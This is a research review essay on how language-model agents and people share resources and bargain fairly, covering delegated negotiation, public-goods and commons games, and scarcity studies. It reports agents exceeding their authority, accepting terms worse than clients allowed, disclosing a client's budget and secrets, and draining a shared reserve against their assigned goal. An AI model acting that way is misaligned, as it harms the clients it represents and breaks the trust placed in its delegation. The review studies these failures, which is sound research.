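An agent that acts for somebody else has obligations that a player spending its own money does not. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns several duties from agency law into automatic checks. The agent must not accept terms worse than its client's limit, exceed its authority or reveal the client's secrets, and it should also be candid and diligent. In simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, rents and medical bills, the best of 17 open-weight models reached the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties 75% of the time, and the worst 6%. Of the agreements reached, 48% breached at least one of those duties. Liu ran the models with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they may do better in normal use.

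Another way to test fidelity is to tell a model what to value and then estimate what it actually values. Abels and colleagues told their models to care only about the environment, which should have produced a weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in the game about a shared loss and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource game. Restraint in that game can also raise the agent's own earnings, which makes concern for the environment harder to distinguish from self-interest.

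How people play themselves is an unreliable guide to what they want from an agent. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. It also discusses experiments about a shared risk, in which most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played themselves.

Fidelity may also require an agent to give up its own idea of fairness. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command that includes OpenAI's rules and the instructions of developers and users. OpenAI does not want the models to pursue the good of humanity on their own, because the company would then have to settle moral questions for everyone. If a user asks an agent to bargain hard and the rules allow it, the agent fails the user by insisting on an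 even split, even though its fairness norm has held.

### What people think fair when a model plays for them

People who deal with an agent also have expectations about its behavior. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people, in representative samples from Britain and the United States, how appropriate various choices were when made by a person and when made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants answered on a four-point scale, coded from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

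In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated each of the eleven ways a dictator could divide £10 in whole pounds. In the second, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible ultimatum offer. One group judged a game between two people, another judged a person's rejection of a model's offer, and a third judged a model's rejection of a person's offer. The table shows how ratings changed when a model replaced the person making the split. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after a correction for testing eleven splits.

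| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Dictator game: rating of the split | Ultimatum game: rating of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* |

Participants rated an even split the most appropriate choice whether the dictator was a person or a model. But they rated eight of the eleven splits less acceptable from a model, including every split that favoured the dictator. The differences were small, at most a third of one step on the scale. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want models to be stingy when the recipient can't refuse. But the even split lost about as much approval as any other split when a model chose it, so some participants may have disliked letting a machine decide at all.

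In the ultimatum game, people found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject a generous one. The researchers' explanation is that an overgenerous model is unfair to the person it serves. This plausibly explains why people disapprove, but rejecting the offer doesn't help that person. If a model offers £8 of its client's £10 and the responder refuses, the client loses the remaining £2 as well. Participants may have seen the offer as a mistake that nobody should profit from.

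Ratings did not differ significantly when a model did the rejecting, so people seem willing to let machines enforce fairness for them. But people's behavior may differ from what they approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to reject high offers when the offers came from an AI. Both of their samples also come from rich Western countries, and norms for delegated play could vary across countries as much as norms for ordinary play do.

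### Hard cases

Suppose an agent divides ten sacks of grain evenly between two households that both have other food. The next winter, one household has lost its stores and needs seven sacks to survive, while the other needs three. Giving each household five again would keep the agent's behaviour constant, but the first household would starve. An agent that switches to seven and three may have been following one rule all along, which is to cover needs first and then divide evenly. Invariance doesn't apply here, because the situation really changed. A floor against harming people might not help either, because it is unclear whether an even split harms the hungry household or merely fails to save it. And if both households needed seven sacks, no division could satisfy a rule against letting anyone starve.

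Generosity that looks like a virtue in a dictator game may be negligence when an agent is negotiating with a client's money. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, but they did so by making concessions the other side was likely to accept, while people tended to bargain within limits of fairness. Openness can cost a client even more. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. In Liu's simulations, a simple program that normally captured 70% of the available gains got none of them once it added a sentence revealing its client's limit. The counterparty in those simulations always exploited the information, which current language models often fail to do.

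*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) concludes from this kind of problem that the central question is whether agents advance their clients' interests, not whether they bargain like people. This is right in that the money is the client's, but it leaves out how an agent should treat the other party. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side of a negotiation without representing that side's interests. By that rule, an agent shouldn't lie about a competing offer, but it doesn't have to give away half of the gains unless its client wants it to.

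A norm can hold and still be a bad one. An agent that offers 10% in every ultimatum game, however the experimenter words it, is perfectly stable. In about half of the populations in Henrich and colleagues' second phase, that offer would also have earned the proposer the most, so a client there might be happy with it. The agent also breaks no reasonable floor. Only the recipients have grounds for complaint, and whether their complaint is justified depends on what is fair, which none of the measurements can determine.

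### Does human variation excuse variation in models?

If there is no single human norm, it may seem unfair to fault a model for lacking one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fairness norms differ greatly between human societies.
2. These differences are not defects.
3. A model's choices also differ from one setting to another.
4. Therefore, the differences in a model's choices are not defects either.

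The contrast between the Machiguenga and Lamalera is strong evidence for the opening premise. The claim that such differences are not defects is harder to accept without qualification. Sharing customs often suit the way people live, but that explains the customs without justifying them to the people who do badly under them.

The main weakness is the comparison between people and models. Human variation appears to follow institutions and experience, such as whaling in large crews or collecting money for a school. It can also be fairly stable, as the project's second phase suggested. A model's answers may instead depend on how the question is presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models from 2024 on survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number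 instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a similar problem when they placed models on a two-dimensional map of national values. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Both studies used opinion surveys, and a model might be steadier when it has to divide money.

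A defender could reply that text is the only experience a model has, so a model that shares more after reading that it is in a whaling village is doing what people do. This is a good reply to the claim that every effect of wording is a fault. In Bin Tareaf's tests, changes of content affected behaviour in about half of the comparisons and changes of form in about a ninth, so most of the sensitivity might be defensible, but the reply doesn't excuse the effects of form. Models also show too little variation where it would be appropriate. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), every model asked about named societies estimated smaller differences between them than surveys had measured.

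Variation within one agent also has different consequences from variation between communities. When two villages have different customs, the members of each can still predict how they will be treated. But if a company's refund agent gives one customer half of the disputed sum and another a fifth because they phrased the same complaint differently, neither could have known what to expect, and the second has been treated unfairly by any village's standards.

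A model whose behavior varied exactly as people's does would not necessarily be acting well. If fishing crews catch all they can from a lake whose stocks are collapsing, an agent that does the same has a response gap of zero but helps to empty the lake, whereas an agent that holds back scores worse even though it may be the only one leaving any fish to breed.

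## What scarcity does to people's cooperation

In some experiments, people take less from a shared resource as it runs low, and in others they take more. One reason for the mixed results is that researchers use "scarcity" for at least five different conditions.

People who fish the same lake can face five kinds of scarcity, and there is little reason to expect all five to push them in the same direction. The lake may hold few fish from the start. Its fish may breed slowly, which lowers the return on every fish left in the water. A full lake may lose most of its fish in one bad season, while people still have habits from better years. Catches may have been poor for generations, giving families time to develop rules for sharing, or grudges. Or a crew may feel short of something else, such as money, while the lake is full, and that feeling leaves the payoffs of fishing unchanged.

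### Small stocks and sudden losses

Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2008), in *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, tested the effect of a small starting stock on 96 students at a Spanish university. Groups of four shared a stock of points, and in each round every player had 20 points to divide between two projects. Each point put into harvesting earned the player 2 points and removed 3 from the stock, while each point put into the other project earned only 1 but added 0.75 to the stock. The game ended after 20 rounds or when the stock ran out, and the players split any remaining stock equally.

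Eight groups started with a stock of 2,400 points, eight with 1,200 and eight with 600. If all four players put everything into harvesting, they would remove 240 points a round and exhaust these stocks in 10, 5 and 3 rounds, respectively. If each put in 4 points, the stock would stay constant. The stock would just last all 20 rounds if players put in an average of 12, 8 or 6 points, respectively.

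Students harvested less when they started with a smaller stock, and they cut back further as the stock shrank. But many groups still ran out early, and the proportion that preserved the stock was the same at all three starting sizes. The students with small stocks may therefore have been no more cooperative than the others. Students who all followed the same rule, "take as much as will last until round 20", would harvest an average of 12 points from the large stock and 6 from the small one.

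A group's history also mattered. Groups that had harvested heavily tended to keep doing so, and those that had started with plenty cut back less as their stock fell. The cause of a shortage may matter too. Rutte, Wilke and Messick (1987), in *Scarcity or abundance caused by people or the environment*, gave 72 people either a scarce or an abundant resource and attributed the scarcity or abundance to either nature or other people. Players took less when the resource was scarce, but the difference was smaller when it was attributed to people.

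*Exogenous degradation in the commons* (Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas, 2015) tested how farmers in rural Colombia responded when a shared resource shrank. The farmers played ten rounds of a game with a constant stock. The researchers then cut the stock moderately or severely, and in some cases restored it. After a severe and lasting cut, the farmers took more. The increase became statistically significant only after more than ten rounds with the smaller stock, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. Moderate cuts made no significant difference.

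*Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas* (Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau, 2015) also found less cooperation under scarcity when users of a shared forest in Ethiopia played a game about cutting trees. Past scarcity can also have an effect. When Colombian farmers took turns drawing from a common supply, those first in line took more if they had already been through a period of shortage than if they had begun with plenty.

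The Spanish students each saw only one starting stock, while the Colombian farmers lost something they had been using. The farmers had also experienced real shortages in their work. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but there is too little evidence to choose between them. Of 123 studies of common-pool games from 1980 to 2021, only a handful varied the size of the stock.

### Slow regrowth

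The evidence on regrowth is also limited but more consistent. In all three experiments that varied the speed of regrowth, people managed the stock better when it grew back faster. In one of them, whatever the players left grew by either 20% or 50% before the next round. A group could take about 17% of the stock each round without shrinking it at the slower rate, and 33% at the faster one. Groups with faster regrowth came closer to the most they could have earned, and their members' harvests were more equal.

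This doesn't necessarily mean that slow regrowth makes people less cooperative by temperament. Suppose four boats fish a lake, and one crew leaves a tonne of fish that all four later split equally, along with any growth. If the tonne grows by 50%, the group gains 0.5 tonnes and the crew's share is 0.375 tonnes. If it grows by 20%, the group gains 0.2 tonnes and the crew's share is 0.3 tonnes. The crew therefore has less reason to hold back when regrowth is slow, even if it cares about the others just as much.

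Harvest size alone can also make people seem greedier than they are. In an experiment where each generation of players left the stock to the next, people took more when regrowth was faster, but they still took less than the amount that was best for the group, and the stock survived better.

### Herders on rich and poor land

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, studied people who had lived with scarcity for years. They recruited 120 Nama people in southern Namibia, nearly all of whom owned livestock that grazed on shared land. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and half where it produced less than 100. On the richer land, 63% of participants called their pasture good or very good, compared with 17% on the poorer land.

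Everyone played each of two games once, anonymously and for real money. One was a public goods game in groups of three. Each player had 10 Namibian dollars (N$10), about a quarter of a day's wage, and each member received N$0.50 for every dollar in the pool.

The other was the joy-of-destruction game. Two players receive N$10 each, and each can pay N$1 to destroy N$5 of the other's money. If both do, each is left with N$4. The destroyer gains nothing, so a selfish player would never do it. Envy and revenge are also poor explanations, because the players start with equal amounts and neither has yet treated the other badly.

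| | Richer land | Poorer land |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to the pool, out of N$10 | N$4.45 | N$4.73 |
| Players who destroyed their partner's income | 23% | 40% |
| Among players who expected their partner to destroy | 69% | 93% |
| Among players who did not expect it | 7% | 22% |

Prediger and colleagues describe destruction as twice as common on the poorer land, though the ratio is closer to 1.7. Contributions did not differ significantly, but with 60 players in each area, the study could easily have missed a real difference of N$1. The evidence on destruction isn't overwhelming either, because the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference in destruction did remain significant in regressions that controlled for players' expectations, herd sizes and other characteristics. Prediger,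 Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, a journal article on the destruction game, add that it also remains significant after controlling for inequality within the groups.

Many people destroy because they expect the other side to do the same. Jeon and Mago (2026) review experiments in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* in which people destroy about 30% of the time when they can. In a related game, about half of the players struck first when both could strike, but only 4% did so when the other player was powerless. Scarcity might therefore increase destruction just by making people more afraid of each other.

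The Namibian figures, however, imply that about a quarter of players in each area expected their partner to destroy, so fear was about equally common in both. The areas differed in how often players with the same expectation destroyed. Destruction by players who expected none is the best sign of hostility, but only about ten people on the poorer land and three on the richer did this. Players also stated their expectations after choosing, with no reward for accuracy, so some may have been making excuses.

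The same people could be both destructive and cooperative. Of the 38 who destroyed, 37 contributed to the pool, and on average they contributed slightly more than the others. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when doing so creates gains for everybody, but worry about falling behind when there are no gains to create. The order of the games also affected contributions, which averaged N$5.30 when the public goods game came first and N$3.86 when it followed the destruction game. That difference is about five times as large as the one between the areas.

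### Did the land cause the difference?

Prediger and colleagues treat land quality as exogenous, meaning that the residents' behaviour did not cause it. Otherwise the causation could run the other way, because uncooperative people might have ruined their pastures or moved to poor land.

Their main argument is that the richer area has rocky ground that lets water soak in, while the poorer area has a different soil that is worse for plants. Satellite estimates covering 23 years show higher plant growth on the richer land throughout. People there also own somewhat larger herds, so if overgrazing were the cause, the richer area should have declined instead. Moving is also difficult because newcomers need permission from traditional authorities and local water associations. No place in the study had seen migration in the previous ten years. In a drought, herders stay on their assigned land and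 may sell animals.

The soil is strong evidence against overgrazing as the main cause. The case against migration is weaker, because ten years without migration doesn't rule out sorting in earlier generations. The two populations share an ethnicity, language, religion and local political institutions, which rules out several other explanations. But the comparison covers only two areas, so any unmeasured difference between them could be mistaken for an effect of the land.

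### Feeling short of money

Experimenters can make people feel they have too little without changing the game they play. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scarcity and Cooperation*, which reports three experiments with 60, 54 and 70 Chinese students. The students estimated how many dots were on a screen while watching their token balance, and they needed at least one token at the end to earn a bonus. The balance stayed around one token for some students and around ten for others. Between estimates, they played public goods games with 8 yuan that was unrelated to the tokens.

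In the first experiment, students could contribute all of their 8 yuan or none. When about 70% of the other players contributed, students with few tokens contributed 58% of the time and those with many contributed 39% of the time. When only about 30% of the other players contributed, both groups contributed about 22% of the time. The second experiment let students choose any amount, and the pattern was the same. When the other players were generous, students who felt scarcity gave 4.69 yuan and those who did not gave 2.40. When the other players gave little, the two groups gave similar amounts.

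The feeling of scarcity brought students closer to what the people around them were doing, but only when those people were generous, so it didn't make students generous in general. Luo and colleagues point out that the students weren't short of the money they were giving away, which may be why some earlier experiments found the opposite.

The third experiment is less convincing. It conveyed the group's approval through bonuses for contributing, but the bonuses also made contributing cheaper. In addition, the statistics meant to confirm that its manipulations worked are the same as the second experiment's and do not fit a sample of 70.

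Bystanders punished less when money was short. In *When resources run short*, Liang and Li (2026) had 70 students observe a series of unequal divisions of 100 tokens as bystanders, with 30 tokens to spend on punishment each time. Each student did this twice, spending an average of 7.00 tokens when promised a fee of 3 yuan and 8.59 when promised 15 yuan. A second experiment tested 41 students twice, two months apart, with similar results.

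Under either fee, students spent more to punish greedier divisions, so they apparently still recognised unfairness but paid less to correct it. Liang and Li concede that part of the drop may be an ordinary income effect, since people with less money spend less on most things. Each student also played under both fees, and when Liang and Li used only the condition each student saw first, the difference was no longer significant. The smaller sample may explain this, but students who saw both fees may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted to know.

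*How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown* (Civai, Caserotti and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 900 people in the United Kingdom in May and August 2020. Participants imagined receiving £100 and chose how much to return to a fund that the council would double and share among residents. Worries about income, bills, groceries or healthcare did not significantly predict their answers, but people who missed social contact and enjoyable activities said they would give slightly more. In a second scenario, participants could give up time outdoors to end the lockdown sooner for everyone, and those who felt a lack of freedom offered less. The correlations were small and the choices were hypothetical, but even within one crisis, people who lacked different things answered differently.

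### Famine among the Ik

Prediger and colleagues limit their conclusion about cooperation to shortages that don't threaten survival, since more severe shortages may have different effects. They cite research from rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft, typically committed by relatives, rise after droughts or floods destroy harvests.

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull did fieldwork from 1964 to 1967 among the Ik, a people of the mountains of northeastern Uganda. His book *The Mountain People* (1972) described them as unfriendly, uncharitable and loveless, and gave examples that included parents abandoning children. Turnbull believed that scarcity had produced a culture of selfishness, and he recommended rounding the Ik up and scattering them in small groups so that the culture would disappear. But 1965 and 1966 were years of drought and severe famine, and several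 children and elders he knew died.

Fifty years later, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, ran dictator games with 120 Ik adults, who divided about a day's wage with an anonymous member of their community. In the plain version, 30 players gave away 23.3% on average. Seventeen earlier studies from other societies averaged 35.4%. The researchers calculated from those studies that the average in a new society should fall between 18.9% and 51.9%, a range that includes the Ik result.

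Some players heard that the recipient was in need, and also answered questions about earth spirits that many Ik believe punish people who don't share. They gave significantly more than players who got neither reminder, though neither reminder had a significant effect by itself. Ik people also told the researchers that they are expected to share more in the dry months they call the hunger season. One man explained that a person who keeps all his grain will run out anyway, and then nobody will help him.

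This is good evidence that the Ik don't have a lasting culture of selfishness, but weaker evidence that they are typical. The predicted range is so wide that almost any moderately generous society would fit it, and the Ik were 12 points below the average. People who trade little in markets tend to give less, which may explain some of that gap. The sample was also small and included only adults who happened to be in the village when the researcher visited.

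Games played after 2015 can't show what the Ik did in 1966. Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have seen real selfishness, but argue that starving people had lost the physical capacity to cooperate. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik in 1983, doubted many of Turnbull's observations. If the Ik were too weak to share, we can learn little from their conduct in the famine about what they thought was right. But their later generosity doesn't prove that the norm of sharing survived, because they could have lost it and rebuilt it over fifty years.

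### A human benchmark for scarcity

Comparing an AI agent with people under scarcity therefore requires knowing which human responses are dependable. One is that people manage a stock better when it regrows quickly, though only three experiments support this. The evidence is stronger that people take more when they don't know how large the stock is. They did so in all 16 studies that compared a known stock with one of uncertain size, and they tended to overestimate how much there was. An agent that became more cautious when it didn't know how many fish were left would differ from people, probably for the better.

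People respond less consistently to a small but known stock. Spanish students took less when the stock was smaller, while Colombian farmers took more. The same agent could therefore have a response gap near zero or a large one, depending on which group the researcher compares it with. The comparison is fair only if the people played the same version of the game as the agent, with the same history of gains and losses, and if the researcher measures each harvest against what the stock could sustain.

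Other results are useful mainly as hypotheses. People on poorer land destroyed more in a comparison of two areas in Namibia, and a feeling of scarcity strengthened generous norms in a few dozen students, but neither sample is enough to show that the effect holds everywhere. They are also a reason to measure several behaviours at once, since a researcher who had run only the public goods game in Namibia would have concluded that poor land made no difference.

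There is no experimental benchmark for how people cooperate when scarcity threatens their survival, because researchers can't ethically starve participants. The human evidence consists of accounts like Turnbull's of the Ik, which people who later worked with them dispute.

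## What scarcity does to language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can empty a shared resource even when it starts full. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the rules for the lake. It holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of 12 rounds, every agent chooses a catch, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5, the lake collapses. If the lake starts full, five agents can therefore take 10 units each in every round.

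Few groups kept the resource going. Only the largest models ever did, and even the best model had a survival rate below 54%. Piatti and colleagues found that letting agents discuss their catches between rounds was key to success. Like people, the agents took more than was best for the group when they couldn't talk to each other.

Many of the agents may not have worked out how much they could take without shrinking the stock, so the failures don't show that they were greedy. Piatti and colleagues also tried prompting each agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, this prompt includes the largest catch per agent that won't shrink the stock, which is 10 units when the lake is full. The groups did better with this prompt, but Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, traced most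 of the improvement to the number rather than the moral principle. Another replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely confirmed the original results, including the advantage of larger models. The survival rates are now mainly of historical interest because the original models date from 2024 or earlier.

### A reserve that refills too slowly

GovSim shows agents creating a shortage. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests how they respond to one by changing only how fast a shared resource regrows. In each game, four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed one household's electricity for 24 rounds. They didn't know how long the game would last, and they couldn't communicate or see what the others had done.

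Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store the surplus in its own battery or give some to a reserve that all four share. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Its battery supplies as much of the remaining demand as it can, and the agent may request the rest from the reserve. If the reserve runs out, the household has to buy expensive electricity from the grid. A household that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four households are 11 kWh short in total.

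The reserve starts at 30 kWh, can hold 60 and refills each day by the following rule:

inflow = r × reserve × (1 − reserve ÷ capacity)

The inflow is zero when the reserve is empty or full. It peaks when the reserve is half full, at r × capacity ÷ 4. The researchers compare this peak with what the households lack:

demand-to-yield ratio = unmet demand ÷ peak inflow

Unmet demand stayed at 11 kWh while r varied. With r at 0.917, the peak inflow is 13.75 kWh and the ratio of unmet demand to peak inflow is 0.8. With r at 0.611, the peak inflow is 9.17 kWh and the ratio is 1.2. Once the ratio exceeds 1, the reserve can't keep supplying everything the households lack, however full it is.

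The table shows the average reserve gap, which is how far the reserve closed below half full, as a fraction of the half-full level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
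| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve until demand exceeded the peak inflow, and then they overdrew it. Each figure is based on ten runs. For every model, the gap was larger in every run at a ratio of 1.1 than in any run at 1.0. At 1.2, the reserve ran almost dry in 29 of 30 runs.

At a ratio of 1.2, for example, a reserve that starts the day at 30 kWh gains 0.611 × 30 × (1 − 30 ÷ 60), or 9.17 kWh, and reaches 39.17. That night, each agent requests the 2.75 kWh it lacks. The reserve supplies all 11 kWh and ends the round at 28.17 kWh, 1.83 less than it started with. Because it is now less than half full, it gains slightly less the next day (9.13 kWh), while the agents still request 11. The loss grows every round until the reserve is empty.

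Actual requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak inflow, or about 11.1 kWh a night, almost exactly what the households lacked. The ratio varied by model, from 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini to 1.48 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, with Grok-4.3 at 1.11. Four agents would also average 1.11 if they stored their whole surplus and requested everything they still lacked, which is 1 kWh in the first round, when the batteries already hold some charge, and 11 kWh in each of the next eleven.

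That habit would also have preserved the reserve at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, without any restraint. Grok-4.3's agents seem to have asked for what they needed throughout, which was harmless when the reserve refilled quickly but ruinous when it refilled slowly. So they probably didn't start out cooperative and turn greedy under scarcity.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result self-defeating because the same agents who drained the reserve later needed it. At a ratio of 1.2, at least 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the game. The households could have prevented this by each using about half a kilowatt-hour less a night, which would have kept the reserve close to half full. Once the reserve was empty, each household was short by 2.75 kWh every night.

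Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure either. The researchers calculated what four purely selfish planners would do depending on how much they valued the future. Such planners preserve the reserve at every ratio in the table if a loss in the next round counts 95% as much as a loss now, but at 90% they drain it about as badly as the models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore compare the models to impatient optimisers, but they acknowledge that poor planning, a weak grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour.

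Impatience also doesn't explain another of their results well. When they sped up regrowth but raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2, the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, while planners with the 90% weight had a gap of 0.19. Agents that only ask for what they lack would do worse in this version, because they would overdraw by 2.7 kWh a night instead of 1.83. This makes habit a better explanation than a fixed degree of impatience.

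The prompt probably contributed to the depletion. It told each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted, and to limit both grid purchases and switched-off demand. It therefore discouraged switching off demand, which was the most direct way to save the reserve. The prompt did warn that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for every agent, including itself. But the agents saw only the reserve's current state and no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't track its decline. The results at low ratios show that the prompt doesn't cause depletion by itself. They don't show what agents would do if a user asked them to look after the reserve, because the researchers used the same prompt throughout.

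By the standards set out earlier, this is a failure of fidelity, since the agents undermined the goal they had been given. It is not evidence that a fairness norm broke down, because the agents all had the same needs and made similar requests, and the rules cut every request by the same proportion when the reserve ran short.

People also manage a stock better when it regrows faster, so the models' behavior changed in the same direction as people's. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because players in the human experiments wanted as much as they could get, while these agents needed a fixed amount, which the reserve either could or couldn't supply.

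### A lake that shrinks

A resource can also lose capacity while agents depend on it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added hunger to the GovSim lake. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if they run out, it starves and drops out for good. Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each.

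In the easiest version, the lake's capacity stays at 100, and it can yield 50 units a round when the agents need 35. In a harder version, capacity falls to 65, and the fish available over the whole game exactly match what five agents need, so they have to save some of the early catch for later. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, and the lake eventually yields only 28 units a round.

All five agents survived to the end in 52.5% of runs in the easiest version, 5% in the harder one and none in the harshest. The last result is weak evidence about cooperation, because the harshest lake can't feed five agents. It can feed four, who together need exactly 28 units. If groups had settled at the number the lake could support, a typical run would have ended with four survivors, but the average was 0.45.

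Bad planning explains some of this. In the harder version, agents had to foresee a decline and save for it with nothing to spare, which would be difficult even for a perfectly cooperative group. The rules also limited how much the agents could hold back, because an agent without savings starved if it caught fewer than 7 units.

The closest human result is that the Colombian farmers harvested more heavily after a severe and lasting cut. But the farmers didn't face starvation in the game, so it is unclear whether people would have done better than Rehm's agents.

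### Spare capacity that agents waste

Agents can also fail to use a resource once it is no longer scarce. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and four rounds to finish it. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A or B, or wait. Server B could always complete two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could complete six. But the status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed server A as unavailable.

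To test whether agents would try server A after it had recovered, the researchers fixed the first two rounds and let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose in the third. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose server A in 1,152 decisions with the basic instructions or with a reminder that the status report described the past. When the researchers added 69 words explaining that the server might recover and provided a more detailed status report, 58% of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it.

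In another test, nine agents had unfinished jobs with one round left, and a shared record showed that server A had just completed a job. The two servers could have finished eight jobs between them, but all nine agents chose server A, which finished six while server B sat idle. With the other eight agents at server A, an agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at server B.

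No model came close to eight jobs. GPT-6 Luna completed 6.04 on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 6.00 each. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 4.88 because too many of its agents chose the smaller server, whereas too few did with the other four models. If each agent had independently picked server A with a probability of about 74%, the average would have been 7.40.

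The agents in these groups were copies of one model reading the same text, so they tended to make the same choice when they needed to make different ones. None was exploiting the others. Giving each agent a different, unexplained random number raised completions to 7.25 for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving all nine agents the same number did not produce this improvement, so the numbers helped by making the agents' inputs differ. The Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all still chose server A when given different numbers.

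A more generous group wouldn't necessarily have done better, because nine agents who all left server A to the others would finish only two jobs. People tend to overestimate a stock of unknown size, but the agents were cautious at first, treating an outdated capacity of zero as current until a prompt suggested otherwise. The comparison is loose, because a person who overestimates a stock damages it, while an agent that tried a broken server would only have lost a turn.

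### The same contribution at every level of risk

Some agents barely change their behavior when the risk of a shared loss changes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a collective-risk game. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they may all lose their remaining units, with a probability they know in advance.

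If each player contributes an equal share of the 120-unit target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. The expected amount is then 40 × (1 − p), which is 36 units at a risk of 10% and 4 units at 90%. The two options are equal at 50%, so a group that cares only about its average earnings should contribute nothing below that risk and exactly 120 units above it.

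The table shows how much each copy of a model paid on average over the ten rounds. The last three columns come from a version that used neutral wording and told players that only their own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
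| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, every model except Grok 4.20 paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. A very cautious player might do this, since even a 10% chance of losing everything can be worth paying to avoid. But four of the five models also paid when there was no risk. Caution can't explain that, and neither can kindness, because the money in the pool goes to nobody.

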